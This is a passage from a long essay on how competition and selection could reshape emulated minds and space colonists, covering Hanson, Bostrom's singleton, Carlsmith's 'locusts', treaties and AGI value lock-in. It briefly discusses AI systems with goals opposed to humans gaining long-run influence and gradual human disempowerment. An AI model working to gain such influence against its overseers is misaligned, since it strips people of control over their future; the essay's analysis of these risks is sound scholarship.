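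The evidence for the model is thin. A survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars found that surrounding matter blocked less than 1% of each star's light. This fits a region that a colonisation wave has passed through and abandoned, but it fits an unvisited region equally well, and Hanson accepts that there is no puzzle if advanced civilisations are extremely rare. He offers predictions that could distinguish the two cases, including a "wall" of colonising activity at some great distance, a local shortage of resources that support rapid growth, and wreckage where such resources used to be. When he wrote, astronomers had neither found these things nor ruled them out.

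The race would probably also start late, because in the model colonists don't leave in earnest until growth at home has begun to slow. Emulations whose economy doubled every few weeks would have little reason to send wealth on a 20-year flight, so selection at home would have plenty of time to change what they want before anyone left.

### Dying out and shrinking

Agents who lose a race like this may still survive. Bostrom distinguishes two ways the outsourcers and joyless workers in his own scenarios could outcompete eudaemonic agents, who keep both consciousness and play. The eudaemonic agents might gradually lose their resources to these more efficient rivals until they die out. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking in number, while their share of all agents and wealth keeps falling.

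The outcome depends largely on property rights. If the law protects what the eudaemonic agents own, they lose only the chance to claim things that nobody owns yet. They might even settle some new territory, though Bostrom, citing Hanson's paper, expects more efficient rivals to eventually get there first. If protection is imperfect, the rivals could rob them in a coup, through many small attacks, or by persuading governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they would be less productive.

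How bad it is to survive with a shrinking share depends on what one values. A society of happy people might keep 1,000 stars forever while its rivals expand from 1,000 stars to a trillion. Its share would drop from a half to one in a billion, yet none of its members would be worse off. Someone who wants humanity to continue could be content with that. Someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good would call it an almost total failure, because nearly all the stars that could have supported such lives went to other uses. Bostrom takes the second view.

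The falling percentage itself doesn't trouble Bostrom. He allows that unconscious robots who own property could be good for eudaemonic agents if they made the total so much larger that the agents ended up with more. A shrinking share is a loss only to the extent that the rivals take things the agents would otherwise have had.

### Growing first and enjoying later

The usual reply to Hanson's model is that a society can keep human values while giving up almost nothing, if it postpones enjoying them. A society that wants to fill the galaxies with happy people can send out the same bare seeds as its rivals, at the same speed, with one extra instruction to turn the territory over to happy lives once there is nothing left to claim. Anyone who cares about the far future has a reason to grow first, whatever they want to enjoy later.

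A simple calculation shows how much difference the timing makes. Suppose two lineages start out equal, and one diverts a share *c* of its growth to things it values for their own sake. While its rival doubles *n* times, it doubles only (1 − *c*)*n* times. Its size compared with the rival's is then

2^((1 − *c*)*n*) / 2^*n* = 2^(−*cn*)

Take an expansion by a factor of 10⁵⁰, which is an arbitrary but suitably huge number. This needs about 166 doublings.

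| Share of growth diverted | Final size compared with the rival |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 part in 10²⁵ |

Diverting 1% therefore leaves the lineage about a third as large as its rival, or roughly a quarter of the total if there are only two lineages, while diverting 10% leaves it with almost nothing.

The final ratio depends only on the total number of doublings given up. The lineage ends up 32 times smaller than its rival whether it diverts half its growth during its first ten doublings or its last ten. But if it waits until the last ten, it has already doubled 156 times, so it has nearly 10⁴⁷ times as much to enjoy. If it diverts nothing until the race is over, it gives up no share.

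The example assumes growth that keeps doubling, which can't continue across space. Bostrom points out that even colonists who expanded in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only as a power of the time elapsed. Once the nearby resources are in use, a lineage's disadvantage depends on how far behind it falls in distance, which may be very little. The craft already has to carry engines, shielding, factories and an enormous store of technical knowledge, and an instruction about what to do at the end would add almost nothing to the load. If the instruction slowed the craft by one part in a trillion, after ten billion light years it would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or under four days at close to light speed, which is far less than the delays chance would cause.

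A gap this small wouldn't decide the race, because the universe is expanding. Galaxies more than some billions of light years away are receding too quickly for anyone to reach, so the race ends before tiny differences can add up. If colonists could keep spreading for ever, the faster ones would eventually surround the slower ones.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the general idea its name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). He was concerned with AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy for gaining similar influence, which they can later use however they like. He accepted that people who care little about the long term would end up with less influence. An AI that cared more might therefore gain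 a one-time advantage, but he didn't think this would change the basic dynamics.

Nothing in the history of life looks much like this. Animals don't plan for distant generations, so evolution had to give them appetites that lead to offspring in the short run. People can plan, but they can't reliably pass on their aims, because children form values of their own. The founder of a charity has the same trouble passing on aims to staff. A copied mind starts with exactly the values of the original, so emulations would be unusually well placed to carry out a plan that takes a million years. Hanson's earlier argument that patient lineages would come to own most of the wealth supports the same conclusion.

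In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people misjudge their long-term interests and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. He argued that an assistant that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than a rival with no such owner. Christiano partly agreed. He thought people might hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, which would be another way for the assumption to fail.

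### What would make human values expensive

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the possible failures in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. He distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith is confident that human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive. He wants to test a future in which AI does the work and human values still decide what the work is for.

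The same distinction limits how far the small-cost reply applies to emulated minds, because the reply only covers preserving an instruction. The seeds don't have to contain anyone who plays, fears death or feels a body, and a lineage competing on speed would leave such minds behind. For most of the race, human traits would then exist only as a description of what to build at the end. If the colonists have to stay human throughout, *c* is the cost of keeping everything that earlier scenarios expected competition to remove.

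Keeping human values could greatly slow the growth of a population near subsistence. Suppose an emulation earns 10% more than it costs to run, which seems to be Hanson's guess, and spends the surplus on copies. If it spends one hour of its twelve-hour day on play that does nothing for its work, its earnings fall by a twelfth. They are then 0.8% above its running cost, so it loses over 90% of its growth. After its rivals had doubled 11 times, its lineage would be about a thousandth of their size. A richer lineage would lose a much smaller share of its growth, and play that restored the worker might not reduce earnings at all.

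Postponing happy lives until the distant future would also require the people who set the instruction to want those lives more than any pleasure available now. Their descendants or machines would then have to stick to the plan even with galaxies at their disposal. Exact copying would help, but learning and enhancement could still change what they want. Before the race began, years of selection at home might already have removed the people who would set such an instruction.

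Carlsmith lists several competitive disadvantages that come from the content of good values. A decent society might refuse to lie, cheat or steal when its rivals don't. The most effective strategy might involve so much suffering or tyranny that adopting it would destroy some of what the society was trying to protect. The society might also have to defend frail biological humans, and it might spend time and resources checking whether its plans are right while its rivals act on theirs. Carlsmith thinks papers such as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) draw on the intuition that something would remain frightening even if engineers could make AI pursue whatever goals they chose, and that disadvantages of this kind are the clearest way to express it.

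Most of these disadvantages can't be measured, and some apply to bad agents as well. A listener pointed out that a rival with nasty aims could also have scruples that hold it back. Carlsmith agreed that he was being "a little cheat-sy", since he could choose whichever rival had the advantage. Still, selection may partly justify that choice, because the rivals with the advantage are the ones that spread.

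### Locusts

Carlsmith's most worrying rivals are "locusts", beings who want only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. They would gladly burn an entire galaxy for a 1% gain in speed. Over ten billion light years, a craft that is 1% slower ends up 100 million light years behind and loses a great many galaxies. To keep pace, a society that wanted to fill galaxies with happy lives would have to burn those galaxies instead.

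It wouldn't have to burn all of them. The outermost tenth of a sphere's radius contains 27% of its volume, and the outermost fifth contains 49%. A society that matched the locusts for 80% of the way and then began to save could still keep about half of the territory it reached, if it gave up little of the contested space in the last stretch. That loss is large compared with a hundredth of a light year, but far from total.

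Whether the society could keep that territory depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. If attackers do, the society would need a large arsenal as long as locusts were nearby, and locusts enjoy building weapons. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics and is surprised by how many people tell him they are sure that defenders would win. One reader of the transcript put the chance that defenders would win at perhaps 80%, and concluded that letting locusts spread freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. This estimate is a guess that treats every world in which attackers have the advantage as a total loss.

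The same reader raised two further problems. Someone with few resources might be able to set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything as it spread. Preventing this would require policing everywhere. A rush to launch the first probes could put anyone who wanted to stop and think at a disadvantage.

Carlsmith treats Hanson's race and the locusts as different kinds of problem. In his view, all the competitors in the race would like to slow down, because each would rather have the galaxies than burn them. They could therefore agree to go more slowly if they could enforce the agreement, and he is fairly optimistic that better technology would help. Locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement, because they want to burn the galaxies.

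Hanson's colonists look like the first case at the start of the race and like the second at the end. In the paper, a colony's value depends only on the descendants it will have at various places and times, and its own enjoyment doesn't count. Colonists who still wanted something else would have a reason to sign a treaty, but selection at the frontier would leave fewer and fewer of them, so an agreement would have to come early. Hanson (2008) later wrote that whether our descendants plunder their surroundings or treat them gently depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

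Carlsmith allows that a world of locusts might have some value. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and they would be conscious if consciousness comes with any sophisticated mind that models itself. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, and a world of constantly changing competitors might be more varied than one filled with copies of a single design. He compares it to nature, which has both good and bad sides. By the end of the talk he regretted the word "locust" and suggested "power maximizer" instead. He still thinks it is plausible that unlimited competition would be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply allow it.

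He concludes that the best futures probably require firm limits on the most extreme competitors, and possibly on reproduction, weapons or the settlement of space. Bostrom goes further and argues that only a single world order could impose such limits. Carlsmith finds the prospect frightening because the people in charge might impose a bad version, or halt growth and learning. He also warns that the problem may arise without a recognisable swarm. People who pursue wealth or power for the sake of something else can come to want them for their own sake, and if that helps them compete, selection will gradually favour that change.

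Limits at home wouldn't restrain anyone who lives elsewhere. When an audience member raised this, Carlsmith agreed that a civilisation meeting fully grown power maximisers would lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race. He doubts such a meeting will happen, because he thinks the simplest explanation for why we see no signs of other civilisations is that life is very rare. Hanson had built his model to show that we could also see no signs of them after a wave of colonisation had passed through.

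## Bostrom's single world order: steering selection by law and tax

Someone would have to impose Carlsmith's limits on extreme competitors. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom argues that if competition would otherwise eliminate consciousness and play, people have only two ways to stop it. They could prevent ruthless kinds of mind from ever arising, or change the conditions so that eudaemonic agents leave as many copies as anyone else. He thinks prevention can't work by itself. Changing the conditions could work, but only under a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level.

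### Why prevention fails

Owners could catch copying errors, and engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any random change would stop it from working. But uploads would still change through learning and enhancement, and to prevent this a government would have to forbid personal experiments and any reorganisation of society. Bostrom finds this undesirable in itself and refers readers to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

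The ban would also come too late, because Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would upload, make many copies and gladly give up leisure to get ahead. If one person in a million is like that, there are about 8,000 of them, and a few would be enough for selection to favor their traits. The ban could work only if they were no longer in the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. He would use prevention only against specific, foreseeable dangers, such as powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

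### Taxing the outsourcers

How many copies a mind leaves depends on its society as well as on the mind itself. Bostrom uses this to answer the objection that his policy would prop up the weak, since laws and customs already affect who is strong. He doesn't want to favour eudaemonic agents everywhere, because unconscious workers could be very useful to them.

He therefore prefers a tax on outsourcing to a ban, with the proceeds going to minds that stay whole. Outsourcing would continue in the jobs where it gains the most. Suppose outsourcers earn 5% more than whole minds, and the state shares the tax equally among the whole minds. If whole minds make up a share *p* of the population, the two kinds end up with the same income when each outsourcer pays

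tax = 5% × *p*

measured against what a whole mind earns. If half the population is whole, the tax is 2.5%. If only a tenth is, the tax is 0.5%, so a society of outsourcers could protect a small eudaemonic minority very cheaply. The subsidy would have to be larger if the whole minds also spent part of the day playing.

Deciding who qualifies is the harder problem, and Bostrom doesn't discuss it. A tax office could check whether a mind buys its arithmetic from a supplier, but it has no test for consciousness. If it paid for visible signs such as jokes and dancing, selection would favour whatever produced them most cheaply, which might be an unconscious program.

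### Why the owners wouldn't pay for it themselves

Bostrom gives three reasons why private spending on eudaemonic lives wouldn't be enough, including the risk of robbery, open or through unfair laws, together with the loss of territory that nobody owns yet. His reasons answer an objection an economist might raise, that people who value such lives can spend their own money on them, and that nobody today thinks the state must tax investment to make people consume.

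The eudaemonic agents' values may also drift. If one copy in a thousand loses its taste for play in each round of copying and none regains it, only 37% of a population that began with the taste still has it after 1,000 rounds, or about 19 years of weekly copying. This happens even if losing the taste brings no advantage. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact", in which an upload about to alter itself first makes a copy and gives that copy the power to undo the change within a set time. That might catch sudden changes but miss drift too slow for the copy to notice.

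Free riding is the remaining problem. Suppose a million people each value the survival of eudaemonic minds at $10, and a fund of $1 million would secure it. The benefit is ten times the cost. But anyone who gives a dollar pays for only a millionth of the fund, which is worth a thousandth of a cent to her, so she spends the dollar on something else. The others do the same, and the fund stays empty. A tax solves this problem, as it does for lighthouses, provided that nobody can escape it by moving.

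### A test with two states

Bostrom claims that only a singleton can steer selection overall. A state that protects leisure can control selection within its borders, but he argues that selection would then reappear among the states themselves.

Two states might have equal economies that would double every four weeks if their owners reinvested everything. If one gives up a fifth of its growth to protect leisure, its economy doubles four times while the other's doubles five. The other's economy is six times as large after one year and 37 times as large after two. If economies doubled every 15 years, as they do now, the same policy would put the first state less than 1% behind after a year, and the sixfold gap would take 195 years to open. Countries today can keep generous holidays partly because their rivals grow slowly too.

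Bostrom expects governments to cut back on leisure in advance if they foresee that it will make their states fall behind. Shulman adds that a country with a large enough lead could disarm the others or spread its values by force.

A state with a smaller economy can sometimes resist a richer neighbour, though. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's. Its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy would suggest. A leisured state with a comparable deterrent might keep its way of life even with an economy a thirty-seventh the size of its neighbour's. But on the same assumptions the gap would reach about 1,350 to one after four years, and deterrence might not work against Shulman's superorganisms, which would accept enormous casualties.

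If the policy used up 2% of growth instead of 20%, the neighbour would be only 43% larger after two years. Bostrom's conclusion that local protection leads to certain defeat therefore does not always follow. It holds if protection uses up a large share of growth, growth is fast, and the larger power can use its size to gain control.

### Treaties and strong defences

Assadi, who wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they won most of the fights over it. He thinks a world government could prevent such a future, but so could strong cooperation between independent states or a lasting advantage for defenders over attackers.

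People sometimes manage a shared resource without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, and the fishers did all the policing themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

Suppose the two states sign a treaty in which each gives up a fifth of its growth for leisure. If one cheats and its partner finds out after four weeks, the cheater's economy is 15% larger than its partner's. If discovery takes six months, it is about two and a half times as large. Once the partner knows, it can abandon leisure too, so the gap stops growing. A 15% lead is little to gain from wrecking an agreement both sides wanted, but an economy two and a half times as large might be enough to win a war. The treaty therefore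 depends on fast inspection, which Shulman's mixed teams of copies would provide.

Assadi discusses other ways to make promises binding. States could deposit large sums they would forfeit by cheating, or jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the agreement by themselves. He also explains why rivals might not trust a machine they had built together. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear inspection software that looked legitimate but approved fake warheads. The winning program could be made to accept an object containing very little fissile material.

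The disagreement with Bostrom is partly about words. He counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, and even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, so a sufficiently firm treaty would qualify. Defence is the real exception because it requires no agreement. The people of the Andaman Islands kept their old way of life for millennia because farmers couldn't reach them by sea. Assadi also counts the plan of growing first and enjoying later as defence, since a society can only stop competing once it is safe.

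He turns the three conditions into a lower bound. If nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defence)

where each factor assumes that the conditions before it have failed. Someone who puts each factor at one half should give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5% chance, leaving aside the possibility that humanity dies out first. To get below 1% with three equal factors, she would have to think each safeguard almost 80% likely to appear when the ones before it hadn't. This is a good argument against complacency, though it gives no help with choosing the numbers.

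### Hanson and Hughes on taxing copies

Taxes on copied minds were already in dispute when Bostrom's paper came out. The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's upload economy a "dismal, elitist utopia" in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Hanson objected on a mailing list in 2006, and a journal published the exchange as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

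In his 1994 essay, Hanson preferred taxing uploads to banning them, with the money going to people who would otherwise lose out. Hughes thought this proposal was grudging. He wanted a guaranteed basic income, limits on copying and a slower transition. He also proposed a law requiring every upload to spend at least 30% of its processing time on unpaid activities of its own.

If the 30% rule were law, an upload could sell only 70% of its time, so it would have to earn 1/0.7, or 1.43 times, its hourly running cost for each hour it sold. In the earlier wage example, copying would stop sooner and there would be about 41% fewer uploads, all with free time. An upload that broke the law and worked all the time would produce 43% more than rivals that obeyed it. If it spent the difference on copies, its line would grow from one in a million to half the population in about 39 rounds.

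Hanson replied that any policy that raised wages a lot would prevent most uploads from existing. In the same example, wages ten times higher would leave room for only one upload in 316. Hughes accepted this and saw nothing wrong with it, because he thinks only people who already exist have rights. Hanson thinks creating someone with a life worth living is good, so he counted the missing uploads as a loss, though not necessarily a decisive one.

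Hughes and Hanson also disagreed about who the poor would be. Suppose a clan has a million copies who each own $10 and need $1 a year to run, while a human owns $20,000 and needs $15,000 a year to live. Each copy owns far less than the human, but the clan owns $10 million, and each copy's savings would last ten years while the human's would last 16 months. Taxing the copies to support the human takes from the poor or from the rich, depending on how one counts. Hughes said he could want a roughly equal society without settling this. He later suggested a parliament with one chamber that represents personalities and another that represents bodies. Hanson leaned towards counting copies separately, because they would soon diverge, and towards giving less help to humans who could become cheaper uploads but refused. Hanson's question needed a better answer than it got, because a tax law has to define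 the taxpayer.

### Watching every computer

Hanson's strongest point was that such a law would be hard to enforce. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run, the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, and a businessman, John Smith, needs 10,000 workers. Obeying the law would cost him $1 million a year. He could instead secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers, and none of the copies would complain. To stop him, Hanson said, officials might have to inspect every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or else work out how many people it must have taken to make each product. They would also have to close any "free wage zone" abroad, which would require global governance. Hughes agreed with him on this.

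Hanson concluded that regulators would struggle to raise wages to more than ten times the unregulated level. Hughes replied that governments don't abandon laws just because people break them. He drove over the speed limit every day and had received two tickets in ten years, but trackers in cars could catch every speeder cheaply, and voters could then decide which limit they really wanted. This answers the objection about cost but not the one about privacy, since such enforcement requires watching everybody.

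Limits on copying would require the least surveillance at the start. If one early emulation needed 10,000 advanced chips or more, as the estimate quoted earlier suggests, John Smith couldn't hide even a single copy in his basement, but he could hide thousands once a copy cost $1 a year to run. Governments would therefore find it far easier to limit copying while hardware was expensive, though few people would see any reason to do so then.

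Other contributors to the published debate looked for gentler methods. The novelist David Brin suggested that the owners of the computers could make the virtual world complicated and slightly dangerous, with islands of calm, so that raising a few well-prepared children worked better than mass copying. This would change fitness without a tax, though an owner who ran a simpler world could presumably undercut the others.

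Bostrom returned to population control in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. According to a review by the blogger Daniel S. Smith, Bostrom argues that nations would have to control population jointly because land is finite. Smith writes that technology makes global coordination both easier and more difficult, and quotes a warning that some of the necessary steps may have to be taken before technical progress makes them harder. Hanson doubted the book's premise in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a review on Overcoming Bias. He thought it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, peaceful and in charge for long, and expected future cultures to change far more than Bostrom's readers imagine.

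### The risk of a bad singleton

A singleton, as described in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed, and it could contain many different societies.

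In his 2004 paper, Bostrom concedes that creating a singleton could raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime, and he leaves open which policies make sense now. When a state adopts a ruinous system today, its neighbours may overtake it, its people can emigrate, and foreign inventions and examples reach it. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so its people would have none of these protections. Better surveillance and mind-control techniques might also make its rule permanent. Hughes recommended the paper to Hanson as a model but thought most people would refuse to live under a despot or a superintelligent machine.

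Competition and a single world authority could each permanently erase human values. Competition might do so slowly, and people could try to stop it before the population had changed too much or spread too far into space. A tyrant with copied police could do so quickly, and no one would be left to stop him. This favours limited, revisable agreements over an early, all-powerful authority, as long as the agreements hold. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to states to international organisations. Assadi accepts the trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that one lasting a million years would still cover only a small part of the time life on Earth has left.

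### Whether anyone could fix values for good

A singleton would have to hold the same aims for a very long time to keep selection under control. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) would make this technically possible for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This claim doesn't address whether any institution will choose to do so.

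Storing the values is the easy part. If each copy of a record has a 1% chance of damage between checks and the copies fail independently, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about three times in 10,000. With 11 copies, it goes wrong less than once in two billion. Keeping the copies in different places would also protect the record against fires and earthquakes. Emulation would let an institution keep its founders' minds instead of written rules, so it could ask them about problems they had not foreseen.

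Applying the values is harder because an AI has to keep learning, which may change what it wants. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that when a difficult question arises, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needs to know, and follow its judgement. The institution could also brief several copies differently and let them argue. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the American constitution.

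The comparison also suggests a weakness, because someone has to tell the ghosts about the modern world, and whoever chooses the facts can influence the verdict. Giving the ghosts several briefings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the same officials might write them all. *AGI and Lock-in* rates preventing drift, and building AI with the intended goals in the first place, as less certain than storing information. An extremely cautious institution could go further and forbid any philosophy that might change its mind, or halt progress altogether, which would bring back the frozen society that Bostrom rejected.

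Outside threats matter less if the institution already dominates. Its loyal systems could outnumber everyone else, and it would only have to watch rivals closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a competing power or leaving by spaceship. The main exception is an alien civilisation that is already stronger. Setting aliens aside, *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that it is more likely than not feasible for a society to stay stable for a trillion years.

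Forethought stresses that death has always limited how long any set of rulers and values could last, and that digital minds needn't die. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Caplan has argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But *AGI and Lock-in* also reports an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, such as coups, so copied soldiers who never change their minds would do more than longer lives to keep dictators in power.

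Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's own case that this century could shape the far future, and calls its earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy". It is also hard to see why the rulers of a stable world would choose to protect play and consciousness in particular. They could use the same techniques to make their own power permanent, or to make permanent a constitution that keeps elections and lets later generations change everything else. *AGI and Lock-in* considers such a constitution plausibly good.

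## Which of these populations would be humanity continuing

Anyone who wanted a permanent constitution to protect humanity would first have to decide what counts as humanity. The seven scenarios would produce very different populations.

| Scenario | What selection favours | How far minds change | What probably remains | What probably goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's em economy | Capable people whose copies work for little more than their running cost | Hardly at all | Memories, friendship, love, jokes | Most free time, most childhoods, most kinds of person |
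| Shulman's superorganisms | Groups whose members accept deletion | A little, through training and small edits | Skill, loyalty | Fear of ending, a long life of one's own |
| Bostrom's "all work and no fun" | Constant work in the most productive mood | Tastes and moods change | Intelligence, consciousness | Play, art, perhaps happiness |
| Moravec's cyberspace | Minds that need the least memory and computing time | The senses change first, then thinking itself | Clear thought | The sense of having a body, then everything recognisably human |
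| Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" | The cheapest supplier of each mental function | Owners take the mind apart | Goals, for a time | The whole mind, perhaps consciousness |
| Hanson's race for space | Colonists who reach new stars soonest | Unspecified | Whatever helps a colony expand | Anything that slows it down |
| Bostrom's singleton | Whatever law and tax reward | As far as the authority allows | Play and consciousness, if the rules protect them | Whatever the rules neglect |

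In the first six, minds or colonies can multiply quickly, they compete for resources, and nobody can make an agreement that binds them all. Bostrom proposes a singleton to solve this last problem.

Some of these losses would also be easier to undo than others. Hanson's economy loses kinds of people but leaves each remaining mind nearly intact, so someone who had kept the scans could bring the others back. Moravec supposed that an advanced civilisation could store one bit per 100 atoms. At his 10¹⁵ bits per mind, scans of all eight billion people alive today would fit into about 16 kilograms of carbon. A population of workaholics could easily keep everyone they had replaced, if any of them still wanted to. An archive would help less if the survivors' minds had changed, because they might no longer see what was worth keeping.

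### Three tests

Whether a population would be humanity continuing depends on the criterion used. It could be that its members still have recognisably human minds and lives (resemblance), that an unbroken line of copying and memory connects them to people alive now (descent), or that their lives matter and contain things we value (worth).

| Scenario | Resemblance | Descent | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
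| Em economy | Mostly | Yes | Probably, if ems are conscious |
| Superorganisms | Partly | Yes | Depends on how bad deletion is |
| "All work and no fun" | Partly | Yes | Little |
| Cyberspace | Not in the end | Yes, but it may grow very thin | Unclear |
| "Mindless outsourcers" | No | In fragments | Perhaps none |
| Race for space | Doubtful | Yes | Only if the colonists stop to enjoy something |
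| Singleton | If the rules require it | Yes | If the rules are good |

These verdicts assume that the copying works and that emulations continue the people scanned, though some philosophers deny the second assumption. They also simplify the cases.

Resemblance is the easiest of the three to check against a list. Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* lists some habits found across cultures, including cooking, dance, dreams, gossip, hospitality, jokes, marriage, meal times, mourning and music. Sotala accepts that people will disagree about which are essential. An em with a job and a spouse would keep nearly all of them, at least in virtual form. A spur that exists for one hour during a contract has no meals, dreams or marriage, though it remembers having had them. If spurs do most of the work, as Hanson expects, most working ems would have human memories but a working life unlike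 any human's.

### A billion copies of one person

Suppose one clan eventually does all the work, and a billion copies of the same lawyer are alive at once. Each remembers a childhood, tells jokes and worries about her clients. Each descends directly from a woman born in the ordinary way, and if her life is good, there are a billion good lives. Individually, the copies do well on all three tests, but nearly all the variety among human beings is gone.

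Ecologists measure this kind of loss with an "effective number" of kinds. If *pᵢ* is the share of the population that belongs to kind *i*, the effective number is

1 / Σ *pᵢ*²

Eight billion different people count as eight billion kinds, and 1,000 clans of equal size count as 1,000. If one clan makes up half the population and the other 999 share the rest equally, the count falls to about four. A population made up entirely of the lawyer's clan counts as one.

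The measure treats two copies as the same kind however long they have lived apart, so it understates the variety among copies with different careers. But different careers can't replace everything that would be lost, such as the languages no founder spoke. People now speak about 7,000 languages. Even if each of Hanson's 1,000 founders spoke three languages that no other founder spoke, about 4,000 would have no speakers at the start of the new era. The real loss would probably be greater, because founders who resemble billionaires and heads of state would mostly share the same few languages.

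So the population as a whole, as well as each of its members, has to resemble humanity. Someone who cares only about how good each life is could be content with the lawyers, but someone who values humanity partly for its many ways of living could not. The archive of scans would only partly comfort her, because it preserves the variety and the line of descent but the people stored in it are not living their lives.

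### How far descent reaches

Descent is the easiest of the three tests to satisfy. Suppose that each round of editing preserves 99% of a mind's memories and habits. Every version is almost identical to the one before it, but after 500 rounds only about 0.7% of the original remains. Parfit's overlapping chains of psychological connection would still link the first version to the last. Humans also descend from fish in an unbroken line, but few people would call human history a continuation of the life of fish.

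In *The Age of Em*, Hanson leaves open whether identity would fade smoothly or in jumps as copies grow apart. Moravec thought a person could survive a complete change of material. He imagined someone whose brain is kept alive while it controls rented bodies by radio. As parts of the brain fail, electronic ones replace them, until nothing of the original body remains. He held that the person's thoughts and awareness would continue throughout.

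The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that scanning a brain doesn't transfer the person to the copy. She points out that a scan that left the brain unharmed would leave the person where she was, beside a copy, and that destroying the brain wouldn't turn the copy into her. If Schneider is right, anyone uploaded by today's destructive scanning methods would die. Humanity might still continue, though, because it already continues through children, and no child is the same person as a parent. A woman could believe that her emulation isn't her and still regard it as something like a daughter.

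In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson counts as a descendant any later thing that an earlier one causes, provided it is similar and tends to cause more things like itself. This definition requires neither memory nor a human body. If you kick a pebble and it knocks another in the same direction, the second pebble is a descendant. A novel by someone who imitates your novel is also a descendant. Most such lines of descent stop quickly or inherit few features, so he thinks they deserve little support. He thinks the descendants most worth helping are those that inherit the most from us, need us most, do least harm to our other descendants and seem most likely to spread in many different circumstances.

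Hanson gives no weights for these criteria, which makes them hard to apply. Colonists who burned whole galaxies to travel faster would score very well on spreading and very badly on harm to others. A small community of happy people around a few stars would score the opposite.

He uses the definition mainly to argue that AIs would be our descendants, the claim readers have disputed most. One commenter on the post wrote that evolutionary biologists use "descendants" to mean biological offspring, and that Hanson hadn't explained why anyone should care about nonbiological ones. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), on a blog about memetics, argues that he confuses genes with memes, which are ideas and habits that people pass on by imitation.

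Emulations don't fit neatly on either side of this dispute. An emulation has no DNA, but it inherits the effects of a particular woman's genes on her brain. It also has her memories, so by most measures it would be a closer descendant than her child, and much closer than an AI that learned from her letters. The "mindless outsourcers" are harder to classify. A mind that gets its language from one uploaded person's module and its arithmetic from another's has many ancestors and may not remember being any of them.

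### Hanson on strange descendants

Hanson expects people to dislike any detailed picture of the distant future, and he doesn't take their dislike as evidence against the picture. In *The Age of Em* he writes that ems would be no stranger to us than we would be to our ancestors. He thinks most of the difference between us and our ancestors came from adapting to new circumstances, though people tend to explain it as moral progress. If he is right, our descendants could reject many of our values and be worse only by our standards.

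Since 2023 he has applied the same argument to AI. *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean anything that codes for behaviour, and argues that culture has carried most human genes in this sense for at least ten thousand years and that we are giving AIs our tendencies towards laughter, friendship, music and law. He compares people who fear AI to someone who forbids anyone to leave Earth in case the inhabitants of space one day outnumber those at home. He thinks evolution gave us a fear of strange rivals who already exist, and that it makes no sense to apply that fear to descendants who don't exist yet.

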